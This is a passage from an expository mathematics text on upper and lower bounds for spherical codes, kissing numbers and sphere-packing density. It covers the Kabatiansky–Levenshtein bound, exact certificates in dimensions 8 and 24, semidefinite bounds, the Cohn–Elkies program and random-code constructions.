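For a given s, the certificate of this kind that gives the smallest bound uses the smallest k for which u reaches s. Since u lies between xₖ and xₖ₊₁, this k depends on how fast the largest zero of Gₖ grows with k.

The recurrence suggests the answer. When k is close to ρn and n is large, it reads approximately

(1 + ρ)Gₖ₊₁ = (1 + 2ρ)tGₖ − ρGₖ₋₁.

Over a short range of degrees the coefficients are nearly constant, so try Gₖ = rᵏ. This leads to the quadratic equation (1 + ρ)r² − (1 + 2ρ)tr + ρ = 0. If its roots are real, the values Gₖ(t) keep their sign as k increases. If they are complex, the values oscillate, and the first change of sign at t means that the largest zero has just passed t. The roots turn complex when t falls below

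2√(ρ(1 + ρ)) / (1 + 2ρ),

and this is the limit of xₖ when k/n tends to ρ. If k stays fixed while n grows, ρ tends to 0 and the largest zero does too. A positive threshold therefore forces the degree to grow in proportion to n.

Set the limit equal to s and square both sides. The equation becomes 1 − 1/(1 + 2ρ)² = s², and its solution is

ρ = a₀(s) = ½((1 − s²)^(−1/2) − 1).

At s = 0.5 this is 0.0774. The certificate has degree 2k + 1, so for large n its degree is about 0.155n.

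It remains to estimate the binomial coefficient. By Stirling's formula, ln C(n + k − 2, k) divided by n tends to H(ρ), where

H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u ln u.

The factor 4/(1 − u) stays bounded and drops out of the rate. The direct form of the 1978 bound is therefore

rate at threshold s ≤ H(a₀(s)) nats per dimension.

Cohn and Zhao write the same formula in terms of the angle θ, using 1 + a₀ = (1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ) and a₀ = (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ).

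### One vector for each point

*Spectral approach to linear programming bounds on codes* (Barg and Nogin, 2005) rederives the bound from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Barg's 2026 paper rewrites their proof for binary codes so that each code word corresponds to one vector in a larger space. A similar argument for the sphere is short and shows why a binomial coefficient appears in the bound.

Rescale the Gegenbauer polynomials to pᵢ = √dᵢ Gᵢ, so that pᵢ² has average 1. The recurrence then takes the symmetric form

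t pᵢ = aᵢpᵢ₊₁ + aᵢ₋₁pᵢ₋₁, with aᵢ² = (i + 1)(n + i − 2) / ((n + 2i)(n + 2i − 2)).

Write the numbers a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ next to the diagonal of a square matrix with k + 1 rows, on both sides, and put zeros everywhere else. This tridiagonal matrix describes multiplication by t on polynomials of degree at most k, with anything of higher degree cut off. (Its entry a₀ is a number of the recurrence, unrelated to the function a₀(s).) Let Λ be its largest eigenvalue. Because the entries next to the diagonal are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem supplies an eigenvector θ₀, …, θₖ with positive entries only. Put q(t) = θ₀p₀(t) + … + θₖpₖ(t). The eigenvector equation then becomes

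(t − Λ)q(t) = aₖθₖpₖ₊₁(t).

At t = Λ the left side is zero, so Λ is a zero of Gₖ₊₁. It is the largest one, xₖ₊₁, and q is a multiple of the Christoffel–Darboux kernel at that zero.

By the addition formula, Gᵢ(⟨x, y⟩) is the inner product of two unit vectors in a space of dimension dᵢ, one of them determined by x and the other by y. Since q has positive Gegenbauer coefficients, we can join these vectors with suitable weights and attach to every point x a unit vector v(x) such that

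⟨v(x), v(y)⟩ = q(⟨x, y⟩)/q(1).

All of these vectors lie in one space of dimension D = d₀ + … + dₖ.

For a code of N points with threshold s, add up (⟨x, y⟩ − s)⟨v(x), v(y)⟩² over all ordered pairs. Pairs of distinct points contribute at most 0, and the N pairs with x = y contribute 1 − s each, so the sum is at most N(1 − s). For a lower estimate, split ⟨x, y⟩ − s into (⟨x, y⟩ − Λ) + (Λ − s). The sum with the factor ⟨x, y⟩ − Λ is nonnegative, because (t − Λ)q(t)² is a positive multiple of pₖ₊₁(t)q(t), a product of two positive-definite functions. The rest is Λ − s times the sum of the squared inner products of N unit vectors in D dimensions. That sum is at least N²/D, by the inequality that came from G₂ in the previous section. If Λ > s, the two estimates combine to

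N ≤ D(1 − s)/(Λ − s).

If the vectors v(x) were exactly orthogonal, there could be at most D of them. When the code points are separated by a wide enough angle, their vectors are close enough to orthogonal that nearly the same bound holds, and the factor (1 − s)/(Λ − s) accounts for their overlaps. As k/n tends to ρ, (ln D)/n also tends to H(ρ), so this proof gives the same exponent as the certificate.

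The matrix also gives a proof of the limit that the recurrence only suggested. Since the numbers aᵢ increase with i, every row sum is at most 2aₖ₋₁. The largest eigenvalue of a nonnegative matrix cannot exceed its largest row sum, so Λ ≤ 2aₖ₋₁. A test vector with equal entries in its last m places and zeros elsewhere gives the lower bound Λ ≥ 2(1 − 1/m)aₖ₋ₘ. If m tends to infinity more slowly than n, both bounds tend to 2√(ρ(1 + ρ))/(1 + 2ρ).

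In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* improved the bound by replacing the single vector at each point with a subspace.

### Restricting the code to a cap

For angles below about 63°, the bound improves if we first bound the number of code points in a smaller piece of the sphere. This step goes back to Sidel'nikov's *New bounds for densest packing of spheres in n-dimensional Euclidean space* (1974) and is analogous to using constant-weight words to bound binary codes.

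For a threshold t between 0 and s, let φ be the angular radius of a cap with sin²φ = (1 − s)/(1 − t). If a code has N points, a randomly placed cap contains Nσ(φ) of them on average, so some cap contains at least that many. In high dimensions most of a cap's area lies close to its rim, and a ring of width 1/n along the rim covers a constant fraction of the cap. By the same averaging, some ring therefore contains at least a constant fraction of Nσ(φ) points.

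Let P be the centre of the cap. A point on the rim has the form x = cos φ · P + sin φ · x′, where x′ is a unit vector perpendicular to P. For two such points,

⟨x, y⟩ = cos²φ + sin²φ ⟨x′, y′⟩.

If ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ s, then ⟨x′, y′⟩ ≤ 1 − (1 − s)/sin²φ = t. The thickness of the ring raises this limit by only O(1/n). So the vectors x′ form a code in n − 1 dimensions with a threshold that tends to t, and any continuous bound on the rate at t applies to them. Sidel'nikov's inequality, as Sardari and Zargar quote it, has n + 1 in place of n − 1, which does not affect the rate.

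The price is the factor 1/σ(φ), whose rate is −ln sin φ = ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)). The full Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound is the best result over all choices of t:

rate at threshold s ≤ the minimum of H(a₀(t)) + ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ s.

At one end of the range, t = s, the code stays on the whole sphere, which gives the direct bound. At the other end, t = 0, the vectors x′ have inner products of at most 0, H vanishes, and the bound becomes Rankin's rate, ½ ln(1/(1 − s)). The caps then have the same radius as in the earlier proof of that rate, since cos²φ = s.

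To find the minimum, separate the part that depends on t, which is H(a₀(t)) + ½ ln(1 − t). It starts at 0, falls to −0.0687 at t ≈ 0.454, and then rises towards −0.0397 as t approaches 1. With t = cos θ, the lowest point satisfies

cos θ · ln((1 + sin θ)/(1 − sin θ)) = (1 + cos θ) sin θ,

and Sardari and Zargar give the solution as θ = 62.997°. For s up to 0.454 the best choice is t = s, and a cap does not help. Above 0.454 the best t stays at 0.454 whatever s is, and the bound becomes

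½ ln(1/(1 − s)) − 0.0687.

Throughout that range it lies below Rankin's rate by the same 0.0687 nats per dimension. For binary codes, the threshold s = 0.454 corresponds to δ = (1 − s)/2 = 0.273, where Barg places the start of the gain from constant-weight words. The two thresholds agree because differentiating the second 1977 bound at the point where it meets the first gives the same equation for θ.

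### The kissing number and s = 0.1

For the kissing number, s = 0.5 lies just above 0.454. The direct bound is H(0.0774) = 0.2782. With t = 0.454, a₀(t) is 0.0612 and H falls to 0.2339. The price of the cap is ½ ln(0.546/0.5) = 0.0440, so

0.2339 + 0.0440 = 0.2779 nats, or 0.4009 bits per dimension.

The cap has a radius of about 73°. In 1,000 dimensions it covers less than one part in 10²⁰ of the sphere, and restricting the code to it lowers the rate by only 0.0003. The linear program itself gives the larger gain, reducing the upper estimate for the kissing number in 1,000 dimensions from about 10¹⁵⁰ to about 10¹²¹, up to lower-order factors.

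The following rates are in nats per dimension.

| Threshold s | Greedy lower bound | Direct bound | With the cap reduction | Rankin's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0176 | 0.0176 | 0.0527 |
| 0.25 | 0.0323 | 0.0839 | 0.0839 | 0.1438 |
| 0.50 | 0.1438 | 0.2782 | 0.2779 | 0.3466 |
| 0.75 | 0.4133 | 0.6350 | 0.6245 | 0.6931 |
| 0.90 | 0.8304 | 1.1036 | 1.0826 | 1.1513 |

At s = 0.1 no cap is needed, and a₀(s) = 0.00252 gives a rate of H(0.00252) = 0.0176. This is a third of Rankin's rate and 3.5 times the greedy rate. The improvement over Rankin is proportionally greatest near 90°, because as s tends to 0 the 1978 bound shrinks like s² ln(1/s), while Rankin's shrinks only like s.

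The rate 0.0176 describes asymptotic growth and is a poor guide to the bound in a particular dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, e^(0.0176n) is about 4 × 10⁷, but the certificate gives a bound of about 6 × 10¹⁵, which is eight orders of magnitude larger. The asymptotic estimate of the degree, a₀(0.1) · 1,000, is only 2.5, but the largest zero of G₅ is 0.090 and that of G₆ is 0.105, and u first reaches 0.1 at k = 6. The resulting bound is still far below the 4 × 10²⁷ that follows from counting overlapping caps.

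The upper bound for binary codes is lower than for spherical codes at the same angle, as expected, because binary codewords are confined to the corners of a cube. For δ = 0.25, the 1977 bound for binary codes converts to 0.2458 nats, compared with 0.2779 for the sphere. For δ = 0.45, which corresponds to s = 0.1, the two bounds are almost equal, at 0.0175 and 0.0176.

### From spherical codes to ball packings

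Kabatiansky and Levenshtein also used their theorem to limit how densely equal balls can fill n-dimensional space. The density Δ of a packing is the fraction of space that the balls cover. An inequality of Sidel'nikov's connects the greatest possible density with spherical codes:

Δ ≤ sinⁿ(θ/2) · A(n + 1, s), where s = cos θ.

Cohn and Zhao give the proof. In a packing of balls of radius 1, the centres are at least 2 apart. A ball of radius R placed at random contains ΔRⁿ centres on average, so some ball of radius R contains at least that many. This ball can be treated as the flat slice through the middle of a sphere of radius R in n + 1 dimensions, and each centre in it can be lifted straight up to the upper hemisphere. Lifting cannot bring two points closer together, so the lifted points are still at least 2 apart. On a sphere of radius R, this distance corresponds to an angle θ with sin(θ/2)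 = 1/R. The lifted points therefore form a spherical code, so ΔRⁿ ≤ A(n + 1, s).

Cohn and Zhao found that the extra dimension is unnecessary for angles of at least 60°. If R is at most 2, projecting the centres radially onto the ball's surface leaves them separated by angles of at least θ. This replaces n + 1 by n and does not change the exponent.

Since sin²(θ/2) = (1 − s)/2, the transfer subtracts ½ ln(2/(1 − s)) from the rate of the code. Rankin's rate then gives −½ ln 2 at every angle, that is, a density of at most 2^(−0.5n) up to lower-order factors. With the direct 1978 bound the result depends on the angle. At 62.997° it is

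0.2339 − 0.6492 = −0.4152 nats, or −0.599 bits per dimension,

and no other angle does better. The cap reduction cannot improve it further, as OpenAI also points out, because the price ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) exactly cancels the change in the factor sinⁿ(θ/2). Passing to a cap and then to a packing gives the same exponent as starting from the threshold t in the first place.

The 1978 bound implies that the density of a ball packing in n dimensions is at most 2^(−0.599n), up to lower-order factors. Levenshtein had obtained an exponent of 0.5237 in *Maximal packing density of n-dimensional Euclidean space with equal balls* (1975). The best packings known to exist have a density of only about 2^(−n). Cohn and Zhao list the 1978 bound as the strongest known only from dimension 115 onwards, but its exponent remained the best until August 2026.

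## Dimensions where the method gives the exact answer

In 1979 Levenshtein, in *On bounds for packings in n-dimensional Euclidean space*, and independently Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, in *New bounds on the number of unit spheres …*, used Delsarte's method to prove that the kissing number is 240 in eight dimensions and 196,560 in 24. No other method had settled either case. Mathematicians already knew codes of these sizes, so each proof needed only one polynomial whose bound equals the size of the code.

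### Eight dimensions

The 240 points come from the shortest nonzero vectors of the lattice E₈. Of these, 112 have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and 128 have every coordinate equal to ½ or −½ with an even number of minus signs. All have length √2 and their inner products are integers, so after scaling to length 1, distinct vectors have inner products −1, −½, 0 or ½.

These four numbers almost dictate the certificate. Equality in Delsarte's proof requires f to vanish at every inner product that occurs, since a single negative value would make the bound larger than the code. The roots −½ and 0 lie inside the interval from −1 to ½, where f may not become positive, so they must be double roots. At the two ends a simple root is enough. The polynomial of lowest degree with these roots is

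f(t) = (t + 1)(t + ½)² t² (t − ½) = t⁶ + (3/2)t⁵ + ¼t⁴ − (3/8)t³ − (1/8)t².

It is at most 0 from −1 to ½, because only the last factor can be negative there. To find f₀, average f over random pairs of points. The odd powers of t average to zero. The even powers have the averages

t²: 1/n = 1/8,

t⁴: 3/(n(n + 2)) = 3/80,

t⁶: 15/(n(n + 2)(n + 4)) = 1/64.

So f₀ = 1/64 + ¼ · 3/80 − (1/8) · (1/8). The first and last terms cancel, leaving 3/320 = 0.009375. Since f(1) = 2 · (9/4) · 1 · ½ = 2.25, the bound is 2.25/0.009375 = 240.

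The other Gegenbauer coefficients must also be nonnegative. Working down from the highest power gives

f₁ = 3/40, f₂ = 15/64, f₃ = 39/80, f₄ = 399/640, f₅ = 9/16, f₆ = 33/128,

so f is a valid certificate.

Because f₁, …, f₆ are all positive, equality also forces ΣGₖ = 0 for k from 1 to 6. This means that any 240-point code is a spherical 6-design: every polynomial of degree at most 6 has the same average over the code as over the whole sphere. We can then count the neighbours of a code point x. Let a, b and c be the numbers of code points at inner products ½, −½ and −1 from x. The averages of t and t³ must vanish, so

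1 + a/2 − b/2 − c = 0 and 1 + a/8 − b/8 − c = 0,

which gives a = b and c = 1. The average of t² must be 1/8, so 2 + (a + b)/4 = 30 and a = b = 56. The remaining 126 points are perpendicular to x. Every optimal code has these counts, and Bannai and Sloane proved that the code itself is unique up to rotation and reflection.

*Stability of optimal spherical codes*, by Böröczky and Glazyrin, proves that a code in 8 dimensions still has at most 240 points when inner products can be as large as ½ + ε, for small enough ε. Any 240-point code that meets this looser constraint lies within a constant times ε of a rotated or reflected copy of the E₈ code. They proved the same for the optimal code in 24 dimensions.

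### Twenty-four dimensions

That code consists of the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, again scaled to length 1. Distinct vectors have inner products −1, −½, −¼, 0, ¼ or ½, and the same reasoning about roots leads to

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + ½)²(t + ¼)² t² (t − ¼)²(t − ½).

Here f(1) = 2025/1024. The averages of t², t⁴, …, t¹⁰ for n = 24 give f₀ = 15/1,490,944, about 0.00001, so f(1)/f₀ is exactly 196,560. The remaining coefficients are again positive.

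Several other optimal codes come from these two. Each point of the E₈ code has inner product ½ with 56 others. Removing the components of those 56 points along the chosen point and rescaling to unit length turns an inner product of ½ into (½ − ¼)/(¾) = ⅓, which gives a code of 56 points in seven dimensions with s = ⅓. The same step applied to the Leech code gives 4,600 points in 23 dimensions with s = ⅓. Delsarte's bound is exact for both, and also for codes of 27 points in six dimensions with s = ¼ and 275 points in 22 dimensions with s = 1/6. Böröczky and Glazyrin reproduce the short list of such codes, which contains one infinite family apart from polygons, simplices and the points on the coordinate axes.

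### Levenshtein's polynomials

Guessing the roots requires a known code to read them from. For a general threshold, Levenshtein found the best certificate up to a certain degree, and his polynomials give the standard explicit bound for finite n. *Levenshtein-type bounds for (a, b)-avoiding spherical codes* (Boyvalenkov, Cherkashin and colleagues, 2026) extends his construction to codes whose inner products avoid an interval, and the derivation also applies to ordinary spherical codes.

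For odd degree 2k − 1, look for a certificate f(t) = (t − s)A(t)², where A has degree k − 1 and A(1) = 1. Then f(1) = 1 − s is fixed, and the best bound comes from making f₀ as large as possible. The allowed changes to A have the form ε(1 − t)U(t), with U of degree at most k − 2. At the maximum, such a change has no first-order effect on f₀, so the average of

(1 − t)(t − s)A(t)U(t)

over random pairs must be zero for every such U. This condition determines A. It is a Christoffel–Darboux kernel like the one in the 1978 certificate, but for polynomials that are orthogonal under the density of t multiplied by 1 − t. The resulting bound is

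A(n, s) ≤ C(n + k − 3, k − 1) · [(n + 2k − 3)/(n − 1) − (Gₖ₋₁(s) − Gₖ(s))/((1 − s)Gₖ(s))].

The formula applies when s lies between the largest zero of Gₖ₋₁ in dimension n + 2 and the largest solution below 1 of Gₖ(s) = Gₖ₊₁(s) in dimension n. Polynomials of even degree, with an extra factor t + 1, cover the gaps between these intervals. For k = 1 the formula is 1 + 1/|s|, and for k = 2 it is the cubic bound of Delsarte and colleagues. In eight dimensions with s = ½, the right choice is k = 4. Since G₃(½) = −1/28 and G₄(½) = −1/14, the bound is 84 · (13/7 + 1) = 240.

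Levenshtein's polynomial can give a much better bound than the 1978 certificate at a particular n. In 1,000 dimensions with s = 0.1, it has degree 11 and limits a code to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ points, while the 1978 certificate gives a limit of 6 × 10¹⁵.

A formula for averages explains both the quality of the bound and when a code can meet it. There are positive weights ρ at t = 1 and wᵢ at the roots tᵢ of f such that every polynomial g of degree at most 2k − 1 satisfies

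g₀ = ρg(1) + Σ wᵢg(tᵢ).

For g = f the sum is zero, so f(1)/f₀ = 1/ρ. Any other certificate g of degree at most 2k − 1 is at most 0 at the roots, so g₀ ≤ ρg(1), and the bound it gives, g(1)/g₀, is at least 1/ρ. For the E₈ code, ρ is 1/240 and the other weights are 56/240, 126/240, 56/240 and 1/240. Each weight is the fraction of code points that have the corresponding inner product with a fixed code point.

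A code meets the odd-degree bound exactly when all its inner products are roots of f and it is a spherical (2k − 1)-design. Such a code therefore has very few distinct inner products for a design of its strength. The E₈ code has four and is a 7-design, and the Leech code has six and is an 11-design. The even-degree bounds add no new cases because, as Boyvalenkov and colleagues recall, a code can meet one only at an endpoint of its interval, where the even-degree and odd-degree bounds agree.

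When no code meets Levenshtein's bound, a polynomial of higher degree may improve it. In four dimensions with s = ½, Levenshtein's polynomial has degree 5 and gives a bound of 26, while Liberti's higher-degree certificate gives 25.56.

### Most dimensions are not sharp

In three dimensions, no certificate can give exactly 12. Twelve balls around a central one have room to move, so the inner products of optimal codes vary continuously. A certificate giving exactly 12 would have to vanish at all of these values, but a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many roots.

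The table below compares kissing numbers with the best bounds from Delsarte's program. Pfender lists these bounds for most of the dimensions shown. The current upper bounds come from Vallentin's survey *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025).

| Dimension | Best lower bound | Best upper bound | Delsarte's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 6 | 72 | 77 | 82 |
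| 7 | 126 | 134 | 140 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 9 | 306 | 363 | 380 |
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 595 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 7,320 | 8,313 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 196,560 |

In 16 dimensions, the upper bound is still 1.7 times the lower bound. The gap does not vary regularly with the dimension, and it closes in dimension 24 only because the Leech lattice is so good.

Computer searches have recently raised many of the lower bounds. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, found 593 points. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how AI agents working together on the EinsteinArena platform then reached 594 and later 604. The upper bound in 11 dimensions is 868. In 12 dimensions, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026), by Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, raised the long-standing record from 840 to 841.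 The upper bound there is 1,355. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new records in nineteen dimensions from an autonomous AI search. The exact value is still known in only six dimensions.

### Inequalities for triples of points

Most of the progress on the upper side comes from constraints on triples. Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin introduced them for the sphere in 2008. Fix a code point z. For two code points x and y, write u = ⟨x, z⟩, v = ⟨y, z⟩ and t = ⟨x, y⟩. After we remove their components along z, the remainders of x and y have inner product t − uv, the same quantity as in the projection argument for Rankin's rate. Now multiply each remainder by p(⟨x, z⟩), where p is any polynomial, and add them up. The squared length of the total cannot be negative, so

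Σ p(u)p(v)(t − uv) ≥ 0,

with the sum running over all ordered pairs x, y. A polynomial p that is large near ½ and small elsewhere turns this into a condition on the close neighbours of z. The pair counts in Delsarte's program cannot express such a condition.

Higher Gegenbauer polynomials in the angle between the remainders can replace their inner product, and each degree gives another family of inequalities. Within one family, the inequalities for all p up to a given degree all hold exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best bound is therefore a semidefinite program, with matrices in place of Delsarte's nonnegative coefficients.

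A certificate is now a symmetric function F(u, v, t) whose sum over all ordered triples of code points is nonnegative by these inequalities. Suppose that F is at most 0 for every allowed triple of distinct points, and at most −⅓ when exactly two of the three coincide. A code of N points has N triples in which all three coincide and 3N(N − 1) in which exactly two do. Hence

0 ≤ N · F(1, 1, 1) − N(N − 1), which gives N ≤ 1 + F(1, 1, 1).

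ERCIM News' *Kissing in higher dimensions* announced that the first computations had lowered the upper bounds in dimensions 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Better implementations later produced most of the current upper bounds. Constraints on four points strengthen the bounds further. According to Vallentin, they give the bound of 77 in six dimensions. In four dimensions they give exactly 24 and prove that the optimal code is unique.

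For years, three-point bounds seemed to be exact in hardly any new cases. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024) found seven more in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*. Three are codes that come from highly symmetric graphs, with 56 points in 20 dimensions and with 50 and 77 points in 21. The other four come from the Kerdock codes, a family of binary codes, and have n² + 2n points with s = 1/√n in n = 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 dimensions.

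In dimension n = 1,024, the pair constraints narrowly fail to give the exact answer. The code has 1,050,624 points, with no inner product between distinct points above 1/32. Levenshtein's polynomial of degree 5 gives an upper bound of n² + (n√n + 3n)/2 = 1,066,496, only 1.5% higher. Cohn and colleagues checked that no certificate of Delsarte's type lowers the bound to 1,050,624, but the three-point program does.

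Matrices also help when the balls differ in size. The average kissing number is the largest average number of contacts per ball that finite packings of balls of any radii can approach. In *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers*, Bockhaus and Glazyrin (2026) replaced each of Delsarte's coefficients with a function of two radii that is positive-definite in the same sense. This lowered the upper bound from 408.4 to 240 in eight dimensions and from 393,120 to 196,560 in 24 dimensions. Both new bounds are exact, so allowing different radii does not raise the average number of contacts in these dimensions.

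Each of these semidefinite bounds was computed for a single dimension. A solver returns approximate matrices, which researchers round to exact ones that a computer can verify. The amount of computation rises quickly with the degree, and the degree needed is hard to predict. Cohn and colleagues needed degrees 8, 9, 10 and 18 for the four Kerdock cases. An exponential bound needs a formula for certificates in all large dimensions, as Kabatiansky and Levenshtein had for pairs. In October 2026 Bockhaus and Glazyrin still credited the best asymptotic bounds on kissing numbers to Delsarte's approach.

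## Small gains on both sides, 1979 to 2025

The exponent of the upper bound did not change for 48 years after 1978, and the exponent of the lower bound still has not changed. For kissing numbers, the upper and lower rates stayed at 0.2779 and 0.1438. For ball packings, the bounds on the greatest density stayed at 2^(−n) and 2^(−0.599n), up to lower-order factors. All general progress in this period was in those lower-order factors. Multiplying a bound by a factor P changes the rate by (ln P)/n, which tends to zero if P is a constant or a power of n. In 1,000 dimensions, the upper and lower estimates of the kissing number are about 58 orders of magnitude apart, and a factor of n² would account for six of them.

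### The Cohn–Elkies program

In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a counterpart of Delsarte's program for ball packings, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. The 1978 packing bound went through spherical codes, while theirs works in Euclidean space directly. The certificate is a continuous, integrable function f on n-dimensional space. As Zargar (2024), in *Stiefel Manifolds and Upper Bounds for Spherical Codes and Packings*, states the theorem, f has to meet three conditions:

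- f is positive-definite, which here means that the matrix with entries f(xᵢ − xⱼ) has no negative eigenvalue for any choice of points;
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1;
- the integral ∫f over the whole space is positive.

Every packing of equal balls then has density

Δ ≤ (v/2ⁿ) · f(0)/∫f,

where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The Cohn–Elkies program is the search for the f that makes the right-hand side smallest.

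Cohn and Elkies used the Poisson summation formula, but the argument with masses from the 1978 paper also works. If the balls have radius ½, their centres are at least 1 apart. Suppose the masses lie in a very large region of volume V that contains N centres. The centres contribute at most Nf(0) to the weighted sum of f, and the terms with the spread mass of −N add up to −(N²/V)∫f, apart from boundary effects. Since the total cannot be negative, there are at most f(0)/∫f centres per unit of volume. Multiplying by the volume of each ball, v/2ⁿ, gives the theorem.

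The bound is exact in 8 and 24 dimensions. Maryna Viazovska found the function that proves this in 8 dimensions, and she and four colleagues then found the one for 24. In high dimensions, every good function f known at the time came from a spherical code.

### Constant factors above

Cohn and Zhao showed how to turn any certificate g of Delsarte's program into a certificate of the new one. Suppose g certifies a bound for codes with minimum angle θ ≥ 60°, and let r = 1/(2 sin(θ/2)), so r ≤ 1. For two points x and y, they integrate g(cos φ) over all points z within distance r of both, where φ is the angle between x and y as seen from z. The integral depends only on x − y, so we can call it h(x − y).

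This h meets all the conditions. For each fixed z the integrand is positive-definite because g is, and integrating over z preserves that. If x and y are at least 1 apart and both lie within r ≤ 1 of z, the cosine rule shows that they appear from z at an angle of at least θ. There g is at most 0, so h(x − y) ≤ 0. With W for the volume of a ball of radius r, the two remaining quantities are h(0) = g(1)W and ∫h = g₀W². Since W = rⁿv, the Cohn–Elkies bound becomes

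Δ ≤ (1/(2r)ⁿ) · g(1)/g₀ = sinⁿ(θ/2) · g(1)/g₀.

This is the same packing bound that g gives through spherical codes. The 1978 bound uses an angle of 62.997°, which is in the permitted range, so the best Cohn–Elkies function gives a bound at least as good in every dimension. The argument does not determine whether that bound is better by an exponential factor.

Cohn and Zhao improved the packing bound numerically by replacing A(n + 1, s) with A(n, s) in the transfer from codes to packings. According to Zargar, this multiplies the earlier packing bound by 0.7915 on geometric average. This is because the bound on codes at 62.997° grows by a factor of about e^0.234 with each dimension, and the replacement lowers the dimension by one.

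The next improvement came from enlarging the radius r. Replacing r with a larger radius R multiplies the bound by (r/R)ⁿ, so even an increase of order r/n lowers the bound by a constant factor. But for some points z, the angle at z between x and y is then smaller than θ, where g may be positive. Sardari and Zargar proved that the integral can stay negative because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. For all sufficiently large n, they reduced the bound to 0.4325 times the one obtained by combining Cohn and Zhao's inequality with Levenshtein's polynomials.

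Zargar used this construction to obtain a factor that tends to 1/e ≈ 0.368, which corresponds to R = r(1 + 1/n). The factor applies to the packing bound from every angle between 60° and 90°. He also proved that 1/e is the best possible constant when g is Levenshtein's polynomial and z ranges over a ball, so any further gain requires a different g or a different way of averaging.

Both results have versions for spherical codes, which use caps in place of balls and project x and y onto the space perpendicular to z. The projection builds the cap reduction into a single polynomial-like function, so the full 1978 bound, cap included, is itself a bound of Delsarte's type. Sardari and Zargar's factor of 0.4325 holds for angles below 62.997°. Zargar's theorem covers any two angles θ < θ′ ≤ 90° and states that

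A(n, cos θ) ≤ ((1 + o(1))/e) · L(n − 1, θ′)/σ,

where L is Levenshtein's bound and σ is the share of the sphere in the cap that reduces θ to θ′. Compared with Sidel'nikov's inequality, the two dimensions fewer and the factor 1/e together multiply the bound by 0.2304 on geometric average.

The theorem holds for angles up to 90° but helps only below 62.997°, where passing to a cap improves the exponent. It therefore improves the bound on the kissing number, which corresponds to 60°, but not the bound for nearly perpendicular vectors, such as s = 0.1.

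All three improvements use an existing polynomial for codes and adjust the geometry around it on a scale of 1/n. The polynomial determines the exponent, so lowering the exponent required a different kind of certificate.

### Larger codes from random ones

The greedy argument guarantees 1/σ(θ) points. Jenssen and colleagues improved this for every fixed angle below 90° by a factor of c·n, where

c = ln((1 + s)/√(1 + 2s)).

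The constant c is 0.0589 for kissing numbers and 0.0041 at s = 0.1. The proof uses a random code from statistical physics, where similar models describe gases of hard balls. We scatter points independently on the sphere, λ of them on average, and keep the outcome only if all of them are at least θ apart. If the resulting code has expected size α, then some kept outcome has at least α points, so A(n, s) ≥ α.

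To estimate α, pick a random point v on the sphere and let T be the set of points in the θ-cap around v that are at an angle of at least θ from every code point outside the cap. Let z be λ times the expected area of T, where the whole sphere has area 1. Two inequalities bound α from below.

The chance that the cap contains no code point is at least e^(−z). If the cap is empty, v could join the code, and in this model α equals λ times the chance that the cap is empty. So α ≥ λe^(−z), which is a strong bound if T is small.

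If T is large, the cap must contain many code points. A point of T conflicts only with points of T within angle θ of it, and on average these fill an area of at most 2σ(q), where q is the radius of the smallest cap that contains the overlap of two θ-caps whose centres are θ apart. For λ = 1/(nσ(q)) these conflicts are negligible, and the cap contains about z code points on average. Averaging over v gives α ≥ z/σ(θ), up to a factor that tends to 1.

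The worst case is the z at which the two bounds agree, where ze^z = σ(θ)/(nσ(q)). Since q is smaller than θ, the right-hand side grows exponentially in n, at the rate c = ln(sin θ/sin q). Since z is roughly the logarithm of the right-hand side, it is about cn, and the code has at least about cn/σ(θ) points.

In *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2021), Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues estimated the same competition more sharply and raised the constant to ½ ln(1 + s). The new constant is 0.2027 for kissing numbers, 3.442 times the earlier value, and 0.0477 at s = 0.1, more than eleven times the earlier value. It happens to equal the difference between Rankin's rate and the greedy rate.

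The largest gain so far for spherical codes is due to Campos, Jenssen and colleagues (2023), in *A new lower bound for sphere packing*. They proved that for every fixed angle below 90°

A(n, s) ≥ (1 − o(1)) · (n ln n)/2 · 1/σ(θ),

and that ball packings of density (1 − o(1)) · (n ln n)/2 · 2^(−n) exist. For packings, their proof scatters an enormous number of candidate centres at random and joins two of them by an edge if balls around both would overlap. A packing is then a set of candidates with no edge between them. If every candidate has at most Δ neighbours, choosing candidates greedily keeps a share of about 1/Δ, which leads back to 2^(−n). The new theorem about graphs raises the share to (ln Δ)/Δ, provided that any two candidates have few neighbours in common. To find such a set, the authors repeatedly select a small random batch, delete its neighbours, and add edges to keep the rest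 of the graph nearly regular.

The gain is again a logarithm. A denser cloud of candidates makes Δ larger, but candidates that almost coincide have almost the same neighbours, which violates the condition on common neighbours. The proof therefore stops at Δ = (√n/(4 ln n))ⁿ, whose logarithm is asymptotically (n ln n)/2. The ratio of the two tends to 1 slowly. In 1,000 dimensions, ln Δ is only 135, while (n ln n)/2 is 3,454.

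Parisi and Zamponi had used methods from physics to predict that the densest disordered packings have density about n ln n · 2^(−n), twice what Campos and colleagues proved. Campos and colleagues suspect that their graph theorem can be improved by the same factor of 2. Even proving the full prediction would leave the exponential rate unchanged.

### Denser lattices

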